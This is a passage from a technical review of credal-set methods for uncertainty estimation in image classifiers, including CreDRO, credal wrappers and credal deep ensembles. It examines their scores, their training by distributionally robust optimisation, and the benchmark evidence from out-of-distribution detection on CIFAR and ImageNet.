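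The box had a higher AUROC than the hull because, on average, it raised scores by a larger factor on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Raising every score by the same factor would not have changed AUROC. With 20 members, the average score on familiar test images was about 9% higher for the box than for the hull. The relative gaps reported by Wang and colleagues imply that it was about 12% higher on the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images.

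Boxes are also faster to score than hulls. For five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 test images, computing the entropy gap took 124 seconds with boxes and 308 seconds with hulls. The networks themselves needed only about two seconds to make their predictions, although Wang and colleagues call the added time marginal. Much of that time probably comes from using a general-purpose numerical solver, since sorting the bounds is enough to find the level c for a box.

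Ensemble size affects the score far more than the choice of set. The table gives CreDRO's average entropy gap on the familiar CIFAR-10 test images, probably in bits, the default in the published code.

| Members | Box | Hull |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.247 |
| 15 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| 20 | 0.327 | 0.301 |

Adding a member to an ensemble can widen either set but never shrink it. If a class probability followed a Gaussian distribution across members, the expected distance between its lowest and highest values would be 2.33 standard deviations with five members and 3.73 with 20. This 60% increase is close to the 65% rise in the box score. The expected variance of the members around their average would rise by only 19%.

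The images and the training data were the same at every ensemble size, so the increase does not reflect greater epistemic uncertainty. A threshold chosen for an ensemble of five members would flag too many familiar images if it were used with 20. The score can still rank inputs well, and AUROC improved with ensemble size, but a score can't be interpreted without knowing the number of members.

### Other ways to score a set

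The entropy gap also depends heavily on where the set lies. The table compares three ensembles, each made of two binary classifiers, and gives each member's probability for the positive class.

| Members | Disagreement score | Entropy gap | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.6 |

The members at 0.8 and 1.0 favour the same class, yet their entropy gap is more than twice that of the members at 0.2 and 0.8, which favour opposite classes. The second pair has the higher disagreement score and the wider interval. The problem with the entropy gap is that one member that is certain makes the lowest entropy in the set zero. The gap then equals the highest entropy, which is supposed to measure total uncertainty.

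Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022) proposed interval width as an alternative for two classes. It is the highest probability the set gives a class minus the lowest, regardless of where the interval lies between 0 and 1. Several other scores apply to any number of classes.

**The generalised Hartley measure.** This measure divides a total probability of 1 into pieces, each committed to a group of classes but not to any class within the group. In the worked example, every distribution in the set gives the three classes at least 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so pieces totalling 0.7 go to single classes. Class 3 never exceeds 0.3, so classes 1 and 2 together always get at least 0.7. That is 0.1 more than their separate minimums guarantee, and this 0.1 is the piece for the group {1, 2}. The group {2, 3} also gets 0.1, {1, 3} gets nothing, and the last 0.1 goes to all three classes together. If m(A) is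 the piece for group A and |A| is the number of classes in it, the score is:

Σ m(A) log |A| = 0.2 log 2 + 0.1 log 3 = 0.248 nats

The sum runs over every group of classes. Ten classes have 1,023 groups, which is manageable, but 100 classes have about 10³⁰.

**Maximum mean imprecision.** Chau and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing the highest and lowest probabilities that the set allows for an event. The simplest version does this for every group of classes and takes the largest difference, which in the worked example is 0.3, from class 2. This also involves many groups, but *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid checking them all. The largest difference equals the largest *total variation distance* between any two distributions in the set. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities.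 For a hull, it is enough to compare pairs of members. B and C are furthest apart, at (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. The paper uses half this distance, 0.15, as its epistemic score.

Another possible measure is the set's **volume**, the share of the space of distributions that it fills. In the worked example, the hull fills 4% of the space and the box 7%. But the hull of five members has at most four dimensions, and the space of distributions over ten classes has nine, so a five-member hull on CIFAR-10 always has zero volume. González-García and colleagues report that volume has had limited effectiveness with more than two classes.

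With two classes and an interval of width w, maximum mean imprecision is w and the generalised Hartley measure is w log 2. Both therefore rank inputs by interval width, and only the entropy gap gives a different order.

González-García and colleagues tested three of the scores in selective prediction on datasets from the KEEL repository. On the 59 datasets with at most ten classes, the average area under the accuracy–rejection curve was 87.1% for the Hartley measure, 86.8% for their distance score and 79.5% for the entropy gap. Computing the scores took an average of 8.7, 0.004 and 9.3 seconds, respectively. As they rejected more inputs, accuracy held steady or rose in about 65% of the steps with the Hartley measure and the distance score, but in only 47% with the entropy gap.

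Aleatoric scores did better still, with areas of up to 89.2%, as expected in a test that also rewards catching ambiguous inputs. The result counts against the entropy gap, which Wang and colleagues use for image classifiers mainly to keep their results comparable with earlier work. It doesn't show which score is best for OOD detection.

### Wrapping an existing ensemble

The simplest way to get a credal set is to train an ordinary deep ensemble and take every probability distribution that stays between the members' lowest and highest probabilities for each class. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) call this a credal wrapper in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. The set's spread comes entirely from the members' different random seeds, as it does in the ensemble itself.

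A box contains many possible predictions, so the wrapper chooses one by moving the same fraction of the way from the lower to the upper bound for every class. The argument for using the same fraction is that nothing in the bounds justifies treating one class differently from another. In the worked example, the lower bounds add up to 0.7 and the interval widths also add up to 0.7. The probabilities must add up to 1, so each class moves 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, of the way up its interval. The resulting prediction is (0.586, 0.229, 0.186), close to the ordinary average of (0.600, 0.233, 0.167).

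The wrapper leaves the networks unchanged, so any difference in AUROC comes from the score. The table shows AUROC for five-member ensembles, with images of house numbers, small ImageNet photographs (Tiny-ImageNet) or ImageNet-O as the OOD inputs.

| Training data and OOD inputs | Disagreement score | Entropy gap of the box | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 89.6% | 93.8% | 94.8% |
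| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 86.9% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 73.8% | 80.2% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 78.8% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 65.7% | 66.2% | 50.2% |

The entropy gap beat the disagreement score on all five pairs, which Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues take as evidence of better epistemic estimates. But on the first four pairs, the entropy of the averaged prediction also beat the disagreement score, by similar amounts. Since the entropy gap approaches a total-uncertainty score whenever one member is nearly certain, some of its advantage may come from measuring total uncertainty. That can't explain all of the advantage, because on ImageNet-O the entropy of the averaged prediction was no better than chance.

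Credal ensembling (Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke, 2025) also starts from an ordinary ensemble. It can discard outlying predictions before taking the convex hull of the rest. The worked example shows the motivation, since removing member B, whose prediction is furthest from the average, would halve the hull's entropy gap from 0.196 to 0.099. But a single outlying prediction may be the only sign that an input is unfamiliar. In Löhr and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the method detected OOD inputs best when it discarded no predictions.

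### Choosing members by likelihood

Löhr and colleagues instead define which models are plausible before looking for them. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to all the training labels together. Its *relative likelihood* is that probability divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting model, and the model counts as plausible if this ratio is at least a chosen threshold α.

For a coin that lands heads in 6 of 10 tosses, the best-fitting value of θ is 0.6. With α = 0.9, the plausible values run from 0.53 to 0.67. This excludes a fair coin, which has a relative likelihood of 0.82. With α = 0.5, they run from 0.41 to 0.77. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that the set grows to include every distribution as α approaches 0, and contains only the best-fitting prediction at α = 1. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), which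 develops a way to compute such sets with less computation, points out that minus twice the logarithm of the relative likelihood is the usual likelihood-ratio statistic. For a single parameter and a large sample, an α of about 0.15 therefore gives the standard 95% confidence interval.

Nobody can list all the plausible settings of a neural network, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with an ensemble:

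1. They train a reference network and treat it as the best-fitting model.
2. They start each member with a large bias toward one class, using different classes for different members. Before training, the members are each certain of a different class, so the box contains every distribution.
3. They train each member until its relative likelihood reaches a target, and space the targets between α and 1.
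4. They take the box around the members' predictions.

The set therefore represents complete ignorance at first and shrinks with training, as it should according to the philosophical argument for sets. The members of an ordinary ensemble instead all start near equal probabilities for every class, and their predictions diverge during training.

To check whether the sets contain the true label probabilities, Löhr and colleagues used datasets in which many people had labelled each example, and treated the distribution of human labels as the truth. Lowering α made the boxes larger, and they contained the human distribution more often, but OOD detection got worse. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 images as the OOD inputs, AUROC fell from 91.6% at α = 1 to 79.6% at α = 0.4 and 70.0% at α = 0.2. Poorly fitting members disagree about familiar images too, so their disagreement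 distinguishes unfamiliar images less well.

Detection works best at α = 1, where the threshold has no effect because every member trains until it fits about as well as the reference network. The method then differs from a wrapped ordinary ensemble, which also reached 91.6%, only in its unusual starting biases. At least with this method, making a set likely to contain the true probabilities seems to be a different goal from making its size reveal unfamiliar inputs.

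### Sets of priors, and a single network

Caprio and colleagues (2024) bring credal sets into Bayesian neural networks by using several priors instead of one. Each prior gives its own posterior, and the posteriors together give a set of predictions. Of these methods, this is the closest to the Bayesian compromise described above, but it takes about as much computation as an ensemble of Bayesian networks. In the same CIFAR-100 test, it reached an AUROC of only 88.0%. Its members averaged 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94% for an ordinary ensemble, so the low AUROC may be due more to less accurate networks than to the way the method represents uncertainty.

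In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues reduce the computation by training one network to imitate the box of a five-member ensemble. For C classes, the network has 2C + 1 outputs: a probability and an interval width for each class, and the fraction that gives each probability's position within its interval. In the worked example, it would learn the probabilities (0.586, 0.229, 0.186), the widths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the fraction 3/7. Subtracting 3/7 of each width from the corresponding probability recovers the lower bounds.

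With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD inputs, the student's entropy gap reached an AUROC of 93.6% with one architecture and 96.7% with another. The disagreement scores of the teacher ensembles reached 90.0% and 89.5%. This comparison changes both the score and the network, so it doesn't show that the student represents uncertainty better than its teacher. With the second architecture, the teacher reached 94.9% when the score was the entropy of its averaged prediction instead of disagreement. The student was much worse calibrated than the teacher. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by over 6 percentage points on average, compared with less than 1.5 for the teacher.

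A student's interval width is an estimate of how much the teacher's members would disagree. The student is trained on familiar images, and its training loss does not constrain this estimate for unfamiliar ones. The good AUROC is therefore an empirical finding that may not carry over to other kinds of OOD input.

All of the spread in the wrapper and credal ensembling comes from random seeds, and the distilled network learns from a teacher whose spread comes from seeds too. In the CreDRO paper, Wang and colleagues say that the sets of priors still depend on random initialisation, and they make the same criticism of relative likelihood. This is only partly fair to relative likelihood, because its starting biases and stopping points are deliberate choices. But those choices do not change which examples the members learn from or how much each example counts.

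## Training members for different shifts in the data

In CreDRO, Wang and colleagues vary how much each training example counts, so that each ensemble member is trained for a different amount of shift between the training and test data. The members should then disagree because of these different assumptions, which are a better reason for disagreement than random seeds. The method combines their predictions into a box credal set and scores that set by its entropy gap.

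### From the average loss to the hardest examples

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the N training examples:

(1/N) Σₙ Lₙ

Here Lₙ is the network's loss on example n. A low average promises good performance only on test data from the same source. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) relaxes that assumption. It starts from a set U of distributions that the test data might follow and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

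minimise the maximum, over all Q in U, of E_Q[L]

If U contains every possible distribution, the worst one puts all its probability on the single input with the highest loss. A more practical choice is to divide the training data into groups, such as patients from different hospitals, and let U contain every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture is then the group with the highest average loss, because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses and can't exceed the highest of them. But this requires enough examples from each group to estimate its loss.

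Another version needs no groups. It gives each training example a weight wₙ and looks for the weights that make the weighted loss as high as possible:

minimise the maximum, over all allowed w, of (1/N) Σₙ wₙLₙ

Without a limit, one mislabelled example could receive all the weight. CreDRO therefore requires the weights to be non-negative, to add up to N, and to be at most 1/δ each, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, every weight must be 1, which is ordinary training. If δ is 0.5, a weight can be as high as 2.

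The worst weights are easy to find. Moving weight from an example with a low loss to one with a higher loss always raises the total. One can keep doing this until the hardest examples have reached the limit of 1/δ and the rest have nothing. The worst case is therefore the average loss of the hardest fraction δ of the examples:

(1/δN) × (sum of the δN highest losses)

This quantity is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level δ, which *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* describes as the mean of the upper tail of the losses. Suppose eight examples have losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.5. The CVaR is 0.9 at δ = 0.5, averaged over the four hardest examples, and 1.5 at δ = 0.25, averaged over the two hardest.

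Neural networks learn from small batches, so CreDRO approximates the hardest examples in the whole training set by picking the hardest ones in each batch. If the four hardest of the eight examples fell into one batch and the four easiest into another, training on the harder half of each batch would give an average loss of 0.8 instead of 0.9. The difference should be small when batches are large and well shuffled.

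### One δ for each member

CreDRO spaces the values of δ evenly between a minimum δ_G, which the user chooses, and 1. For member i of M:

δᵢ = δ_G + (1 − δ_G)(i − 1)/(M − 1)

The default minimum is 0.5. With five members and batches of 128 images, this gives:

| Member | δ | Images used per batch | Weight of each image used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 64 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 80 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 96 | 1.33 |
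| 4 | 0.875 | 112 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1 | 128 | 1 |

In each training step, a member computes its loss on all 128 images, sorts the images by loss, and updates its weights using the average loss of the hardest ones. It makes a new selection for each batch, so an image it has already learned can drop out and return later if its loss rises. Wang and colleagues do not let δ_G go below 0.5, because a member that trains on only a few very hard images makes large and unstable updates early in training. With the sorting, training five members took only about 5% longer than training an ordinary ensemble.

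This arguably simulates a shift, because hard examples may come from minority groups in the training data. Giving these examples more weight prepares a member for test data in which those groups are more common. But the limit on the weights also limits the size of the shift. With δ = 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of the training data can make up at most 10% of the weighted data, and with δ = 0.9, at most 5.6%.

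An example can also have a high loss because its label is ambiguous, and the members then disagree because of uncertainty that is not epistemic. Suppose that all training inputs look the same and 80% of them have a positive label. An ordinary network learns to give the positive class a probability of 0.8. A member with δ = 0.5 learns from the half of the examples with the highest losses, which includes all the negative ones. Negative examples therefore make up 40% of the selection, and the best prediction becomes 0.6. The five members predict 0.60, 0.68, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80.

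These predictions continue to differ however many examples there are. With unlimited data, the true probability is known and the epistemic uncertainty is zero, but the entropy gap is still 0.173 nats. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* proves more generally that CVaR is not a proper scoring rule, so the true label probabilities need not minimise it. When the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) and only the part of each loss above 0.5 counts, the best prediction is about (0.61, 0.39).

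The problem shrinks when the data contain many easy examples. If half the inputs in the example above were unambiguous and the network had learned them, a member with δ = 0.5 would drop exactly that half, and all five members would give the ambiguous inputs a probability of 0.8. CIFAR-10 is closer to this case because most of its images are clear, but noisier data could be closer to the original example.

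### Credal deep ensembles

Credal deep ensembles used DRO before CreDRO did. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues introduced them in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Each network predicts an interval of probabilities for every class, so even one network gives a credal set.

The last layer of such a network has two outputs per class, a midpoint and a half-length. Applying the ordinary softmax separately to the lower and upper ends of these intervals can give a lower bound above the upper bound. The method therefore computes the bounds for one class at a time, moving that class to the end of its interval while keeping the other classes at their midpoints. Suppose that three classes have midpoints of 2, 1 and 0, and the half-length for class 1 is 1. With all classes at their midpoints, class 1 would have a probability of 0.67. Its lower bound is

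exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.42

and its upper bound is

exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.84

Training uses a different loss for each bound. The upper bound is trained with ordinary cross-entropy on the whole batch, which assumes, optimistically, that the test data will resemble the training data. The lower bound is trained only on the hardest fraction δ of the batch, which reflects a pessimistic assumption about the test data. If class 1 is the correct label in the example above, the upper bound contributes a loss of 0.17, and the lower bound contributes 0.86 provided the example is among the hardest. The two bounds share the same midpoints, so training cannot push all the upper bounds to 1.

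All members use the same δ, 0.5 by default, and the ensemble averages their lower bounds and their upper bounds. Averaging removes differences between seeds as the ensemble grows, and the remaining width of the interval comes from what each network learned. In the CreDRO paper, Wang and colleagues object that disagreement among these members still comes mainly from random seeds, since the members share one δ. Credal deep ensembles do not use that disagreement as their score, so the objection applies better to the credal wrapper, which takes the extremes of ordinary members.

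The width depends heavily on δ, though. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.625 reduced the average entropy gap on familiar images from 0.356 to 0.061, and raising it to 0.969 reduced the gap to 0.022. AUROC for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs, stayed between 88.3% and 89.9% for all tested values of δ. So δ sets the scale of the score but has little effect on how the score ranks inputs. The scale of the starting weights has a similar effect in Young's linear ensembles.

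Credal deep ensembles detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary ensembles did, but much of the difference came from the choice of score. With images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, five-member credal ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 96.6% using the entropy gap, while ordinary ensembles reached 89.6% using the disagreement score. When both used total uncertainty, the figures were 95.7% and 94.8%. On ImageNet, however, the difference was large even when both used total uncertainty. With ImageNet-O as the OOD inputs, the credal ensembles reached 67.6% and the ordinary ones 50.2%.

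### Separating the training from the score

CreDRO also changes both the training and the score. Wang and colleagues include an ensemble with CreDRO's training and the ordinary disagreement score, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The credal wrapper does the reverse, scoring ordinary members by the entropy gap of a box. The table gives AUROC for ensembles of 20 small residual networks (ResNet18) trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

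| OOD inputs | Seeds, disagreement score | DRO, disagreement score | Seeds, entropy gap | DRO, entropy gap (CreDRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| House numbers | 94.8% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 90.0% | 91.1% | 91.6% | 92.7% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.9% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 96.4% |

On CIFAR-100, changing the training and changing the score each add about one percentage point, whether or not the other change is made. On house numbers, each change adds 0.9 points by itself and 1.7 points when the other is already in place. On scenes and clothing, changing the score adds more than changing the training. Someone who already has an ordinary ensemble can therefore get about a third of CreDRO's improvement on house numbers, and more than half of it on the other three datasets, without retraining.

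Wang and colleagues also tested ImageNet photographs. On these, the four other credal methods built on ensembles of ordinary or credal networks score about a point lower with 20 members than with 15, which doesn't happen on any of the other datasets. The 15-member results therefore look more reliable. They follow the same pattern as the table: 88.7% for seeds with the disagreement score, 89.8% and 89.9% when only one of the two is changed, and 90.9% for CreDRO.

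The comparison does not include the entropy of the averaged prediction, so part of the gain in the last two columns may come from measuring total uncertainty, as with the credal wrapper.

CreDRO training helped more on house numbers with five ensemble members than with 20. With five, it raised AUROC from 92.4% to 95.3% using the disagreement score and from 93.8% to 96.6% using the entropy gap. On CIFAR-100, it again added about one point. Five CreDRO members reached 91.4%, close to the 91.6% that 20 ordinary members reached using the same uncertainty score.

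Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), whose software package *probly* has its own benchmark, also found that how an ensemble is built can matter more than how its predictions are represented. Their evidence comes from selective prediction on ImageNet with total uncertainty as the score, where the methods that beat a single network included both credal sets and ordinary distributions over predictions. In the CIFAR-10 table, however, the representation matters at least as much as the training on most of the datasets.

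### Random weights, wrong labels and corrupted images

Training members on different examples might improve an ensemble even if the examples are not hard. As a control, Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to randomly chosen images in each batch instead of the images with the highest losses. They ran this control on CIFAR-10 after replacing 10% or 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. Wrong labels are difficult for CreDRO because a mislabelled image can have a high loss without belonging to any minority group. The table gives AUROC for five-member ensembles.

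| Method | CIFAR-100, 10% noise | House numbers, 10% noise | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | House numbers, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 84.9% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 83.8% |
| CreDRO | 87.1% | 92.2% | 83.6% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary seeds with a box | 86.2% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Credal deep ensembles | 85.9% | 86.4% | 82.6% | 81.0% |

Choosing images by their loss was clearly better than choosing them at random. On CIFAR-100, random weights did worse than ordinary training, so variety among the members was not enough by itself. CreDRO was not the best in every comparison. With 20% noise and pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs, it reached 89.8%, while credal deep ensembles reached 93.3%.

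Wang and colleagues argue that CreDRO tolerates wrong labels because their losses are erratic, while minority groups have consistently high losses and so are selected more reliably. This is doubtful for much of training, because a network that has learned the classes but not yet memorised the wrong labels will have a high loss on every mislabelled image in every pass through the data. At 20% noise, a batch of 128 contains about 26 mislabelled images. If all of them are among the hardest 64, they make up 40% of the selection.

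The members' accuracies seem to support the explanation, but calibration would be a better test of whether wrong labels distort the predictions. At 20% noise, the member that trained on the hardest 64 images was the most accurate of the five, at 85.4%, and the one that used all 128 was the least accurate, at 83.8%. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If wrong labels make up 40% of the selection, a network can give the correct class a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8 and still classify the image correctly. Wang and colleagues report calibration only for clean training data.

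They also tested images corrupted by noise, blur and other effects at five levels of severity. For CIFAR-10 they fine-tuned a larger, pretrained residual network, and for CIFAR-100 they trained a wide residual network from scratch. CreDRO distinguished the corrupted images from the originals better than the other methods did at every level. Its main competitors were credal deep ensembles and the DRO-trained ensemble with the disagreement score. The latter has the same members as CreDRO, so CreDRO's advantage over it comes from the entropy gap and not from the training.

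The credal deep ensembles have no results for corrupted CIFAR-100 images because the numerical solver had trouble computing the entropy gap for their intervals, which were about a tenth as wide as CreDRO's. Detection on these images did not improve steadily as the corruption became more severe. Wang and colleagues suggest that the severity levels reflect what looks severe to people, which may not match what is unfamiliar to a network.

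### Do the different values of δ explain the gain?

Wang and colleagues attribute CreDRO's results to training the members for different degrees of shift. If they are right, the gain should shrink when all the members are trained for nearly the same degree. The table compares the default range of δ with a much narrower one, using ensembles of five members.

| OOD inputs | Ordinary seeds with a box | CreDRO, δ from 0.9 to 1 | CreDRO, δ from 0.5 to 1 |
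|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| House numbers | 93.8% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| Places365 | 90.4% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 94.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

With the narrow range (δ_G = 0.9), the members train on 115 to 128 of the 128 images in each batch. This is close to ordinary training, yet the ensemble keeps nearly all of its gain over ordinary seeds. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that CreDRO is robust to the choice of δ_G. They argue that no single value of δ matters much because the ensemble contains several. But in this range all the values are close to 1, and the same result would also be expected if most of the gain had another cause.

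Concentrating the values near 0.5 or near 1, instead of spreading them evenly, also had little effect, changing AUROC by at most 0.3 percentage points.

#### The member that should be ordinary

The last member of every CreDRO ensemble has δ = 1. It uses all the images with equal weights, which Wang and colleagues describe in their conference slides as standard training. Its accuracy should therefore match that of an ordinary member. In the 20-member ensembles, however, it reached 95.6% on the CIFAR-10 test images, while the ordinary members averaged 94.3%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about eight times the standard deviation between runs, which is about 0.16 percentage points at this error rate by Jordan's formula.

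The other CreDRO members were between 95.2% and 95.5% accurate, whatever their value of δ. The member trained without DRO improved as much as they did, which suggests that DRO did not cause the improvement, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it did. Some other part of the training probably differed between CreDRO and the ordinary ensembles. Wang and colleagues state that they used the same settings for all methods and reproduced the other methods from Löhr and colleagues' published code, so the cause is unclear.

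This matters because better-trained networks may detect unfamiliar images better regardless of δ. The results on familiar images fit this explanation. With five members, the average width of a class's probability interval on those images was 0.018 for CreDRO and 0.021 for ordinary seeds. If the different values of δ added much disagreement, CreDRO's intervals should have been wider. More accurate and more confident members would be expected to produce narrower intervals, which help detection as long as the intervals for unfamiliar images do not shrink as much.

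The experiments with wrong labels are less open to this objection, so they are better evidence for loss-based selection than the larger comparison on clean data. The member with δ = 1 was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the average for ordinary seeds at 10% noise and 0.6 points less accurate at 20%, and CreDRO had a higher AUROC than ordinary seeds at both levels. It also beat random weights at 20% noise, although the members with δ = 1 in the two ensembles had nearly the same accuracy, at 83.8% and 84.1%.

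#### One shared δ, and a comparison by other researchers

Training all the members with the same δ below 1 would show whether the variety of values matters or only the emphasis on hard examples. The CreDRO paper does not report such an ensemble, but Wang and colleagues had tried one in the paper on credal deep ensembles. They trained 15 ordinary networks with δ = 0.5, formed ensembles of five from them and compared these with credal deep ensembles. Setting their results beside those of the ordinary ensembles in the same paper shows what DRO did by itself:

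| Five-member ensemble, disagreement score | Ordinary training | δ = 0.5 for every member |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 93.3% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC on house numbers | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet | 86.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 75.8% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC on house numbers | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet | 78.8% | 75.3% |

DRO with a shared δ of 0.5 made both accuracy and detection worse, except for a small gain in one comparison. CreDRO's first member also has δ = 0.5, but its accuracy was 95.4%, above that of the ordinary members in its own comparison. The two papers' results therefore conflict on whether DRO raises or lowers the accuracy of a single network. The papers used different architectures, image sizes and optimisation methods, any of which could explain this conflict, and could also explain why varied values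 of δ helped in one paper while a single value hurt in the other. A fair test would train three ensembles with otherwise identical settings: one with δ = 1 throughout, one with δ = 0.5 throughout, and one with different values.

The optimisation method could matter because dropping easy examples also changes the size of each training step. For an example with loss L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for the correct class has size 1 − exp(−L). Among the eight examples with losses from 2.0 down to 0.1, the four easiest contribute only 16% of the total of these sizes. If training drops those four and doubles the weight of the rest, the update points in much the same direction but can be nearly twice as large. A member with δ = 0.5 may therefore resemble an ordinary network with a higher learning rate.

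CreDRO's main experiments used stochastic gradient descent, in which larger gradients produce larger steps. The earlier experiments with a shared δ used Adam, which rescales its steps and largely cancels a constant change in gradient size. Different step sizes could therefore explain some of the difference between the papers, and some of the variety among CreDRO's members. The control with random weights does not rule this out, because the mean loss over a random half of a batch has the same expected gradient as the mean loss over the whole batch. Training ordinary members with different learning rates would test this more directly.

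A later comparison by researchers who develop competing credal methods found almost no advantage for CreDRO. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.8% on CIFAR-100 for both CreDRO and ordinary seeds with a box. On house numbers, CreDRO reaches 97.2% and ordinary seeds 97.1%. The best results for ordinary seeds in the CreDRO paper, at any ensemble size, were lower, at 91.6% and 96.1%. This is consistent with the original advantage having come largely from how the ordinary members were trained.

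### Inputs that no reweighting can produce

Even a gain measured in a perfectly controlled comparison would not show that CreDRO's members had been trained for the kind of shift in these tests. CVaR covers only distributions that reweight the training distribution. By the formal definition in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, none of these can give probability to an event that has zero probability under the training distribution. For example, CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, so reweighting it cannot produce a set of house numbers.

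Reweighting can represent a shift in the proportions of groups that are already in the training data. If 5% of a hospital's slides come from an older scanner, a member with δ = 0.5 can be trained for test data in which the share is 10%. Reweighting cannot represent a scanner that produced none of the training slides, as in Wang and colleagues' medical test on Camelyon17.

Different weights could still help indirectly with unfamiliar inputs, because members that learned from different mixtures of the same photographs may extrapolate differently. Their disagreement may then be more informative than disagreement between members trained from different seeds. But if the training mainly prepared members for modest shifts, it should help most with images that resemble the training data. With 20 members and the entropy gap, it added 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-100, which has small colour photographs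 like those in CIFAR-10, but 1.2 points on grey pictures of clothing and 1.7 on house numbers.

Young's two-region example shows the limit most clearly. Its training labels are coin tosses from one region that reveal nothing about the other. For every value of δ, predicting one half for each label gives the lowest CVaR on those tosses, so reweighting does not change what the members learn from them. Any disagreement in the other region would have to come from the random seeds and how each network extrapolates.

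## Benchmarks: does disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers judge CreDRO and most other epistemic scores mainly by how well they detect images such as house numbers, which reweighting CIFAR-10 cannot produce. Wang and colleagues explain that they do this because epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth. Researchers cannot check whether 0.1 nats is the right value for a particular photograph, but they do know which dataset it came from. A high AUROC for OOD detection has therefore become the usual evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty well.

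### What the test assumes

This inference assumes that a correct epistemic estimate would be higher for OOD inputs than for familiar ones. Even an exact Bayesian calculation does not guarantee this, since the posterior variance of a linear model can be zero for an input from a different source. D'Angelo and Henning (2022) similarly argue that a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty away from the training data depends on the prior, and that common priors need not make the network more uncertain about OOD inputs.

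A high AUROC also does not establish that a score detects gaps in what the classifier has learned, because the score may be responding to some other difference between the datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs and FashionMNIST of grey pictures, so a program that measured only how colourful an image is would separate them almost perfectly. A high AUROC does not show that the score has the right scale, either.

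### Disagreement on ImageNet-scale tests

Using disagreement as a detector assumes that ensemble members differ more as inputs move away from the training data. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) note that researchers usually demonstrate this on low-dimensional toy data. They tested it on photographs instead, training five residual networks with different seeds on 200 ImageNet classes. Their nine out-of-distribution sets included other, similar ImageNet classes, plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, medical images and random noise.

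The table compares scores computed from the same five networks. The single-network rows are averages over the five. Energy is a score based on a network's outputs before the softmax.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR at 95 | FPR at 95, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 86.0% | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, disagreement score | 83.5% | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 88.1% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
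| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 88.2% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| One network, energy | 88.6% | 47.7% | 46.2% |
| Ensemble, average energy | 90.2% | 43.4% | 40.1% |

The main text of the paper does not define the positive class for the FPR at 95, but each column uses one convention, so the scores within a column are comparable. The disagreement score from five networks did worse than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, its FPR at 95 was 31 percentage points higher, and Xia and Bouganis report gaps of 30 to 40 points on some of the OOD sets.

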